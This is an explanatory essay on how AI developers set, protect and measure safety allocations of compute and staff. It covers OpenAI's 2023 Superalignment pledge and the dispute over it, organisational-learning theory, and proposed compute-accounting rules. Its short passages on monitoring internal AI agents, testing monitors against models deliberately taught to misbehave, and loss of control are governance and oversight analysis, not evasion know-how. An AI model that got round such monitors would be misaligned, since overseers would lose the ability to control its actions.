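# How AI developers should size and protect the share of effort devoted to safety

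## What a safety allocation is and why it has to compete

A safety allocation is the part of an AI developer's computing capacity, staff and money that goes to making its models less likely to cause harm. Some researchers study how to detect hidden aims in a model, others test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and engineers run filters that stop people from using a model to plan an attack. All this work uses resources that the company could otherwise spend on building a more capable model or serving its existing customers. A few developers have put a number on their safety allocation. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

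### Compute, staff and money

Compute is computing capacity, meaning the AI chips a company can use, weighted by how powerful they are. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier.

AI developers spend much of their money on compute. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Compute was the company's largest operating expense, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

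Staff decide what the chips run, design experiments, write training code, interpret the results and are accountable when a safeguard fails. Staff and chips can only partly replace each other. A safety team of forty researchers with no chips cannot try its ideas on a large model, and chips produce nothing without people to direct them.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among inference, capability research and safety research. Inference means running a finished model for customers, to answer questions or write code. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of training them. Safety research looks for ways to make those models less likely to cause harm. With x, s and i as the shares of capability research, safety research and inference, Gan writes x + s + i = 1. A safety allocation has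 to compete because any increase in s must come out of x or i.

An hour on much the same chip can go to answering a subscriber's coding questions, running a tiny part of the training for next year's model, or helping test whether a monitoring program catches a model that researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave. In the prospectus for its share offering, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and adds that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so there is no idle reserve to give a safety team. Forlini reports that Anthropic has also built software that assigns workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This flexibility has limits, though. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, as might happen with chips installed for training once the training stops.

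A chip-hour also has a market price. SpaceX trains its Grok models in its Colossus data centres and rents part of the capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). Epoch AI reports that prices per chip-hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. A finance department can therefore calculate quite precisely what a safety experiment costs in lost sales or rent, but it has no comparable figure for what the experiment is worth.

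Developers mostly keep private how they divide compute among the three uses. Gan's model assumes a reference split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, but this doesn't describe any actual company. Gan notes that one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. If other developers are similar, safety teams probably compete for chips mainly with capability research rather than with paying customers.

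### Safety research and safeguard operations

Safety work includes research and operations, and their costs change in different ways. Safety research builds knowledge of how to make models safe. Safeguard operations are the daily running of existing protections, such as classifiers that detect misuse and monitors that watch AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

The operating side of safety work is already large. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the oversight of agents working inside the company, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on it, gives the volumes. One system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards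 and flags about 100,000 a week, of which the 50 or so most serious go to a human reviewer.

Costs of this kind rise with usage. If agents take twice as many actions next year, the monitors have twice as much to check, whether or not anyone has learned anything new about safety. Research costs depend instead on a decision to do research, and in Gan's model that research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger from every later AI model. A developer could therefore truthfully report rising safety spending for years while its work on unsolved problems stalled. The boundary isn't always clear, since inventing a monitor is research and running it is operations, but the transcripts it flags may feed the next round of research. Even so, an allocation that combines the two reveals little about either.

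### Compute as research labour

Head count, which until recently gave a fair idea of how much research a company put into safety, is becoming a worse guide because AI systems now do part of the research. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, IT之家 reports. Claude did not operate fully on its own in any category of work that Anthropic measured. To get these figures, Anthropic sampled some 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how the company carried them out, and had a separate Claude grade the degree of automation. The exact percentage calls for some caution because Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model, but that would less easily explain such a large increase in six months.

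Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety, or 20 percent of its research labour. If the developer adds AI agents that do the work of another 1,000 people and gives safety 5 percent of the compute that runs them, safety's share of all research labour drops to 12.5 percent. If the agents do the work of 9,000 people, it drops to 6.5 percent, even though nobody has left the safety team. As agents do more of the research, safety's share of the labour approaches its 5 percent share of the compute.

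According to IT之家, Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute understates the effort behind it. That is a fair objection when people do the thinking and run small experiments, but it becomes weaker as agents take over the labour, because agents need compute too. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development already used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, about twice the roughly 6 percent used for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the trend, "given enough compute", points to an AI system that designs its own successor.

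A constant percentage of compute is a growing amount when total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a 5 percent safety share provides twice as much compute half a year later. Compute for capability research grows at the same rate, but better models also speed up that research. By the end of the scenario, the same amount of compute produces capability progress ten times as fast as at the start. Whether safety research speeds up as much depends on how much of it the new models can do.

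### Why exploitation crowds out exploration

Organisations faced this kind of problem long before AI. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gave the standard account, in which two activities "compete for scarce resources". Exploration is the search for new possibilities through experiment, risk-taking and discovery. Exploitation is the refinement and use of what an organisation already knows how to do. A firm needs both, because if it only explores, it collects half-developed ideas and masters none of them, and if it only exploits, it gets stuck with adequate methods and never finds better ones.

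March argued that exploitation has an advantage over exploration because its returns are more certain, come sooner, and appear closer to the people who made the decision. Managers who learn from experience will therefore come to favour exploitation, even where exploration is the better investment.

In this invented example, a firm can spend $1 million on refining its product and get $1.05 million back within the quarter, nearly every time. If it reinvests for three years, it ends up with about $1.8 million. Or it can put the million into a three-year exploratory project that fails nine times in ten and returns $30 million one time in ten. Exploration is clearly better on average, returning $3 million. But suppose the firm starts with 20 percent of its budget in exploration and at each quarterly review moves a tenth of the remaining exploratory share to whatever has been making money. Although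 each review follows the evidence available at the time, the exploratory share is below 6 percent after twelve reviews, when the first exploratory projects come due.

The drift reinforces itself, because practice makes a firm better at what it already does, so it has more to give up by doing anything else. March also simulated an organisation whose fifty employees hold beliefs about thirty facts. The employees gradually adopt the organisation's official view, and the organisation updates that view from employees whose beliefs are more accurate. The organisation ended up knowing more when employees conformed slowly, since it could learn only from people who still disagreed. When the facts changed over time and nobody joined or left, the official view became more accurate for a while, then declined until it was no better than chance. March chose the model's rules, so these results show that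 the mechanism can work, but the later empirical studies have to establish the size of the effect in real firms.

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) extended the argument to organisations' tendency to overlook distant times, distant places and failures. Successful discoveries tend to spread to other firms, while the firm that explored bears the cost, so every firm has reason to wait for another to go first. People also learn almost nothing from rare disasters they have not experienced. The paper's example is nuclear safety, where engineers go years without a major accident and probably come to think their plants are safer than they are. Companies make this worse by promoting people whose risks turned out well, and those people then set the budgets.

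They also described a timing problem that closely fits AI safety: "By the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it", but before then nobody can say exactly which knowledge to acquire.

This crowding-out has exceptions. Fang and Levinthal (2012) found that in problems with several stages, exploitation can do worse even in the near term, and that exploration holds up because people can recognise signs of value at intermediate steps. A safety team whose project shows such signs, for instance a monitor that catches more planted misbehaviour than last quarter's version, can probably defend its budget fairly well, but a team studying how to control systems that do not exist yet has little to show at a quarterly review.

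### Where the comparison with safety holds and fails

Safety research shares the features that make exploration vulnerable. Its benefits are late and uncertain, and they often go to people far removed from the team that gave up the chips. Its results are also hard to judge. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper on organisational search, distinguishes discovery problems, where it is hard to find a good option among many, from evaluation problems, where it is hard to tell whether an option is good even after finding it. Safety research often involves both. A developer might go a year without a catastrophe because its methods worked, or because it had not yet met a model dangerous enough to defeat them.

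Capability research also involves a lot of exploration, so March's distinction between exploration and exploitation does not separate it from safety research. The two differ mostly in who benefits when a gamble succeeds. March showed that when many rivals compete for first place, a firm gains from more variable results even if its average result falls somewhat. That can justify a risky bet on a new training method, but a risky safety project seldom puts anyone in first place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that its core business plan is AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Under such a plan, even very speculative capability work has a commercial case.

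Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Ordinary exploratory research has a milder form of this problem, which patents partly fix by letting inventors charge for their inventions, but a company cannot charge for a disaster it prevented. Some safety work pays for itself, because customers want reliable models and some safety findings also make models more capable. A company would fund that work anyway, so the difficulty is in funding the rest. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. That duty does not specify how much should go to safety.

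Safeguard operations are exploitation in March's sense because they are routine, engineers can measure them daily, and failures show up quickly. The crowding-out that March described can therefore happen inside the safety budget, with monitoring and filtering displacing research while the total looks adequate.

The comparison is weakest for irreversible harm. In the tradition March worked in, a firm that misses its targets starts searching for something better. If it fails to adapt and goes out of business, another firm takes its place, and Levinthal and March thought this cycle might even be efficient for the economy as a whole. Neither adaptation nor replacement can correct the worst outcomes in AI. Gan's model treats loss of human control over AI as permanent, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists loss of control among the risks that automated research could amplify. Most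 AI failures are much smaller, and developers do learn from them. But waiting for bad results to find out whether the safety share was too low works only for harms the developer can survive.

A developer that wants to do better has several decisions to make, and a vague answer to an early one can make the later ones meaningless. It must first define what counts as safety work and what total to measure it against (in Gan's reference split, 5 percent of all compute is 9 percent of research compute). It must then choose an amount and decide whether to take that compute from customers or from capability research, since only the second delays new capabilities. Next, it must decide whether safety staff sit in their own unit or among the teams that build the models, and how to stop managers who are short of chips from borrowing the safety staff's. Because people outside the company bear much of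 the risk and cannot see into its data centres, it also needs a way to prove to them that the allocation is real.

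## What happened to OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team, Superalignment, and pledged a large amount of compute to the team's research problem. Within eleven months OpenAI had closed the team, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything near the pledged amount. OpenAI replied that it had never meant the compute for one team. No other promise of a safety allocation has such a detailed public record, and much of the dispute is about how to read one sentence.

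### The wording and the purpose

The team's subject was superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such AI could arrive within the decade and that the company had no way of reliably controlling it. Developers then shaped a trained model's behavior mainly by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they preferred. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes software too complicated for its reviewers to follow, they may reward it for code with a hidden flaw.

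Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, which is the study of how to make AI do what people intend. The team would check that this system was trustworthy, partly by training other models to misbehave and seeing whether its tests caught them. It would then use "vast amounts of compute" to have the system work out how to align stronger ones. The team gave itself four years to carry out the plan.

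OpenAI promised superintelligence alignment "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over the next four years. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. The summary at the top of the same page more loosely assigned the compute "to this effort", in the same sentence that announced the team. OpenAI also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the compute belonged to the team, but they had little reason to think that ChatGPT's misuse filters would count towards the 20 percent.

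That summer, Leike told Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the base for the 20 percent was all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had on order. He said the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team with more skill at scaling up methods might use a lot of it. In another podcast interview that summer, Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he first said the compute was for "this effort" and then widened that to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". Leike co-led the team, and his remarks, made long before the dispute, support OpenAI's later claim that the pledge didn't belong to one team.

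One of Wiblin's listeners had already pointed out that OpenAI's total compute was growing every year, so 20 percent of the 2023 amount might end up being a small share of it. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, and that it was far more than three times as large. He was also fairly confident that the team would get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. Wiblin's introduction to the episode described the pledge as "over 20% of their computational resources", and many later descriptions also left out the words "secured to date".

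### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI never allocated the pledged compute, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who were cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune magazine investigation (Kahn, 2024). The team instead received a much smaller amount through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers with new projects could request "flex" compute, which was chip capacity beyond their budget. The sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

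A four-year pledge spans sixteen quarterly budgets. Without a fixed entry in those budgets, the team had to compete for its compute every quarter against projects with nearer deadlines. March expected exploration to lose ground under these conditions.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But the same source said the shortage of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

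The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, publicly regretted it, left the board and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortage had affected the team from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly true if an early shortage became worse.

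These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said the company had never done so. Anonymity makes the details harder to check, but Leike made the central complaint under his own name. When he resigned on 17 May 2024, he wrote, without giving a figure, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

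### The closure and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever's departure had become public earlier that week. After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work. Placing safety researchers on other teams can be sensible, but here it also removed the only group whose compute outsiders could compare with the pledge.

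The next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a joint statement, which Brockman posted and a forum copied as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They promised rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and safety research "targeting different timescales", but did not mention the 20 percent pledge. They also accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases. Kahn took this as a turn towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. That fits the statement's emphasis, but Altman and Brockman also named scalable oversight among the hard problems ahead. This means using AI to help people judge work they can't judge alone, and it was one of the Superalignment team's main subjects.

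Later that month, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards over 90 days and make recommendations to the board. At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was training its next frontier model.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent "of its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was devoting instead. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was upholding the commitment, which he described as at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, to be spent on AI safety over several years. He maintained that the commitment had always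 applied to safety work across the company. In a post on X the next day, Altman also described the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV, 2024).

OpenAI was right that its original wording allowed other teams to use the compute. But Kwon and Altman also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. A monitor that checks ChatGPT conversations for abuse could then count, so OpenAI could get closer to 20 percent with work it would have done anyway. Altman also made the pledge sound larger by leaving out the limit to compute secured by July 2023, which made it sound like a share of all the compute OpenAI would ever own. Neither Altman's post nor Kwon's passage on the pledge included a figure for compute used so far.

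### Evidence from 2026

The first public estimate of the team's actual share came in April 2026, almost two years after the team closed. The New Yorker reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. This fits what Kahn's sources had said. Tech Brew doesn't specify whether the figure is a share of chips or of computing power. The difference matters because if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 1.5 percent of a company's chips has only about 0.5 percent of its compute. Tech Brew also doesn't specify whether the total is OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or the larger amount it had later.

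The estimate covers one team, so it doesn't measure how much compute all of OpenAI's safety work received. Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A total that included "safety-adjacent" work could be large and still contain little research on the problem OpenAI named in 2023.

Witnesses in the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI testified about the company's safety teams, but said less about the teams' compute. Musk, a cofounder, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", as reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, named for artificial general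 intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. She testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on products while she was there. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of work the closed teams had done.

Under cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell about the massive amounts of compute that AI development requires. She agreed that commercial products needed it but thought it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice (2026) report on her testimony includes no comment from her on the 20 percent figure. It also dates the Superalignment team's closure to the end of 2024, but reports from the time date it to May of that year. The later date is probably that of the AGI Readiness team's separate closure.

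KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's mission and structure, so the verdict did not settle the dispute over compute.

### The arithmetic of a fixed base

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge, and the total then tripled every year. The pledge covers 20 percent of the original 100 units, however large the total becomes. If safety gets 20 units every year, its share of the total in year *n* is 20 / 3^(*n* − 1) percent. The table compares this with the other two readings that Kahn's source described, assuming an early amount of 1 unit a year for the last one.

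| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

A developer that gave safety 20 percent of its total compute each year would give it 800 units over the period. OpenAI's pledge comes to 80 units on the most generous reading and 20 on the other two. Leike's point about purchase orders raises the pledge figures somewhat. If OpenAI had as much compute on order in July 2023 as it had running, the base would be 200 units and every percentage in the table would double, but the percentages would still fall at the same rate.

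Tripling is probably a cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. If the pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had at the start of that period, about 100,000 H100s, then 20 percent was about 20,000 chips. That would have been a lot for a team of 25, but by the end of 2025 it would have been only about 1.2 percent of the company's compute.

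A fixed amount of compute can be enough for some work, since an experiment that needs 1,000 chips still needs 1,000 chips after the rest of the company has grown. But the team wanted to test its methods on the largest models and eventually to run many automated researchers, and the compute for both would tend to grow with the models.

Using most of the compute late could also have made sense. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale, so 20 units in the first year might have been more than the team could use well. The schedule in the last row of the table could have been a sensible plan if OpenAI had written it down and set a date for the increase. Without that, neither the team nor outsiders could tell whether OpenAI was following a late schedule or breaking its promise. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that most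 of the compute is to come.

Whether the reported 1 to 2 percent met the pledge depends on how the pledge is read and which total the percentage refers to. As a share of compute in July 2023, it is far below 20 percent and clearly below 5 percent, but about right for the early years of a late schedule. If it is instead a share of a total that was tripling each year, that total would have grown to about 260 units by May 2024. The 5 units due under the "5 percent a year" reading would be just under 2 percent of that, so at the top of the reported range the team could have been receiving its full allocation.

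### Why the promise was so easy to miss

The fixed base would have made the allocation a small share of the total by the third or fourth year, even if OpenAI had delivered every chip. But the Superalignment team ran short in its first year, when 20 percent of the base was still a large part of the total, so the fixed base can't explain that shortage. The lack of a schedule did more damage then. OpenAI had set no amount for any particular quarter, so managers could refuse each request without visibly breaking the pledge, and the team had no figure to hold them to.

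OpenAI also never said who would receive the compute. As Leike had explained, it had good reason to let other teams use some of it. But a company can share an allocation among several teams while making one person responsible for it and recording what each team uses. OpenAI announced no such arrangement. When the Superalignment team said it was short of compute, OpenAI could answer that the pledged compute was for the whole company, and nobody outside could add up what the rest of the company had used.

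No outsider had the right to check whether OpenAI kept the pledge. The senators came closest, but they had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell them. An auditor with access to the compute records could have settled the question. Even the board depended on management for information. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified in the Musk trial that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was talking about Altman's conduct in general, not compute, but a board with those doubts could hardly have vouched for a compute figure.

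The allocation therefore depended on Sutskever, who could argue for it as cofounder, chief scientist and director. Five of Kahn's sources thought the team's position worsened once he was gone. One source disagreed, saying the shortage dated from the start. If so, the team couldn't get its compute even while he held all three roles.

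## Deciding what counts as safety work and measuring it

A safety share is the effort that a developer counts as safety work, divided by the total it compares that effort with. OpenAI's executives later restated both quantities in its 2023 pledge more broadly. For the percentage to be meaningful, a developer has to define both quantities before it announces a figure and keep records that would let someone else calculate the same figure.

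*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a method for recording how AI companies use their compute. It was designed to support what the paper calls pacing, which means slowing AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on capability research. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026) proposed disclosures of this kind as a first step towards pacing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The same records can also show how much compute goes to safety.

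### Logging the work and converting the chips

Dean and Larsen start with a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. Each entry records who ran the job, when, on what type of chip, and for how many chip-hours. Entries for research also include the code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents the work started. Entries for monitoring programs link to the work each program monitors. Entries for customer use record whether the company will train later models on the conversation, and include the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep one.

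Links between jobs matter more as agents do more of the research. Suppose a safety researcher asks an agent to build a test for deception, and the agent launches forty jobs, ten of which generate data later used to train the next model. Without links, all forty would probably appear in the log under the safety team's name. A reviewer who has the links can trace the data to the training run and count those ten jobs as capability research.

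The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. If it has 10,000 H100s and 10,000 newer chips that each do the work of 2.5 H100s, it has 35,000 H100-equivalents. Safety researchers who use 2,000 of the H100s then have 10 percent of the chips but only 5.7 percent of the compute. This step would have removed one of the doubts about the 1 to 2 percent reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team. No single conversion rate is right for every job, because a chip that is twice as fast as another at training may be three times as fast at answering customers. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates they use.

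Dean and Larsen count as idle any spare chips kept ready in case others fail, chips that are down, and new racks that have not started work. Companies should report idle compute separately, because otherwise they could credit it to whichever purpose looked best. For the same reason, the safety share should count only compute that safety teams used, not compute reserved for them. If a developer reserves 5 percent of its chips for safety and half of them sit idle, safety teams have used 2.5 percent.

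### Where capability research ends

After logging and converting, the company has to sort the jobs, which requires judgment. Dean and Larsen would use both AI and human reviewers. They count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that this is hard to define precisely.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition under which a large cut in "capabilities activities" would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjusted or redescribed their work to escape it. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is. Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet these requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition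 because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and leaves room for outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt some work, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

When a project is hard to classify, they would rather count it as capability research, because wrongly counting it as safety does more harm. If a company files a harmless safety project under capability research, its reported safety share is a little too low and the project is subject to any limit on capability work. If it files a capability project under safety, the project can grow without limit, and other teams learn that they can get more chips by describing their work the same way.

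This preference suits a safety allocation too, but if mixed work never counts towards the safety share, a manager who has to reach a target will favour projects with no commercial use, even when a mixed project would reduce the danger more. If their definition proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, narrow product work or both. That could still work for a limit on capability research, but not for a safety allocation, because without the safety exemption no work would count towards the safety share.

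Some of a company's non-capabilities research and development isn't safety research. In the version of the pacing proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) treat "non-capabilities R&D" and safety research as the same thing. But under Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow product development, a team designing a better phone app could count as non-capabilities R&D. A developer needs to exclude such work from the safety share it reports.

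Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, so the public can see some of what the category includes. Companies would pick the projects at random, with each project's chance proportional to its size. With 30 independent draws, a mislabelled project that used a tenth of the category's compute has about a 96 percent chance of being picked at least once. One that used a fiftieth has about a 45 percent chance, so a company could still hide a lot of mislabelled compute by splitting it among small projects.

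Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is right for adding up compute, since a tiny job barely changes the total however it is labelled, but it is less certain that the total tracks progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and estimated how much compute was needed to develop them. Among the innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. If ideas that need little compute can matter that much in capability research, they can presumably matter in safety research too, and measuring safety work by its share of compute will miss them.

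### One breakdown, several percentages

Dean and Larsen illustrate their method with an invented company. It uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and another 2 percent to serve customers whose conversations feed back into training. Safeguard classifiers take 4 percent. Capability research takes 64 percent, other research takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. (The blog version describes the 2 percent as part of the 19, but the figures add up to 100 only if it is separate.)

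Suppose that all of the "other research" is safety research. The company could then truthfully report any of the following figures.

| Counted as safety | Compared with | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safety research | All compute | 4 / 100 | 4.0% |
| Safety research | Compute in use | 4 / 93 | 4.3% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Safety research and safeguards | All compute | 8 / 100 | 8.0% |
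| Safety research and safeguards | Compute in use | 8 / 93 | 8.6% |
| Safety research and safeguards | Research compute and safeguards | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, although the company has done the same work. Dean and Larsen add the 2 percent that feeds back into training to capability research. If the company does the same, its research compute rises to 70 and the 5.9 percent figure falls to 5.7 percent.

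Each denominator also misses some changes. If the company moves 14 units from customers to capability research, safety research still has 4 percent of all compute, but its share of research compute falls from 5.9 to 4.9 percent. If the company instead rents 50 more units for new customers, safety's share of all compute falls to 2.7 percent, while its share of research compute stays the same. A developer that wants to show how it balances safety against capability should use research compute as the denominator, and should publish the figure for all compute beside it so that readers can see what the whole business is doing.

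The total should cover the compute a developer uses, whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that five frontier developers use for research and inference, rather than what they own, because some of them mostly rent from cloud companies. Anthropic rents capacity in SpaceX's data centres, so a count based on ownership would attribute its experiments there to SpaceX. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most. If a developer pays a contractor to generate training data on the contractor's chips, the developer's log omits that capability research and its measured safety share rises.

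Measurement error also matters more when the share being measured is small. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to game it, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is tolerable when measuring capability research, which uses about two-thirds of the total in their example, but it is larger than the example company's entire share for safety research.

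### Work that is hard to classify

Much of what the industry calls safety work also makes models more useful. For example, a method that helps human reviewers find mistakes in long computer programs makes it easier to catch a model that plants flaws on purpose, but it also gives the company a better signal for training the model to write good programs. Suppose that in Dean and Larsen's invented company, 10 of the 64 units of capability research were mixed work like this. Under their rule, safety research is 4 of the 68 units of research compute, or 5.9 percent. If the company counted the mixed work as safety, the figure would be 14 of 68, or 20.6 percent. It could then announce that it had met a 20 percent target without shifting any compute to safety.

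The simplest protection is to report mixed work on its own line. Readers who think it should count can add it to the safety total, and researchers don't have to pretend that it has only one use. The distinction also matters when a developer commits to a constant safety share before it knows how well its safety methods will work. In Gan's simulations, the developer gives up little by doing so, unless the safety work also advances capability.

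Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and only some of them count as safety work. Dean and Larsen group evaluations with internal coding agents and other inference that a company runs for itself, then split the group by effect on capabilities. Their sample log includes a research job that runs evaluation code on a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks for training models by trial and error. Nobody could tell from the file names whether the job was checking for dangerous behaviour or choosing the better of two training methods.

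A workable rule is to classify a test by the decision its result informs. If a developer uses a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon to decide whether to release the model, the test is safety work. A coding test that the training team runs every night to check whether its latest changes helped is capability research. Some tests inform both kinds of decision. The release committee may use a hacking test to judge how dangerous a model is, while the training team uses the same test to decide what to improve. A strict version of this rule would count that test as capability research, or at best as mixed.

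Training a model to follow instructions has a stronger claim to be alignment than most work, since a model that ignores what people ask for is hard to control. But it also turns a text predictor into a product, so under the strict rule it belongs with capability research. Training a model to refuse requests for help with an attack is much narrower, and a developer could reasonably call it safety work. Both kinds of training may happen in the same run. If 3 percent of the examples in the run teach refusals, the developer can make a case for crediting about 3 percent of the run's chip-hours to safety, but not all of them.

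Misuse classifiers are easier to place. Running them is a safeguard operation, which counts as safety work but belongs on a separate line from research. In the illustration, including them raises the safety total from 4 to 8 percent of all compute. Developing a new kind of classifier is research, and a developer can separate the two in the log because different teams run the jobs for different purposes.

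### Agent monitoring and OpenAI's 20 percent

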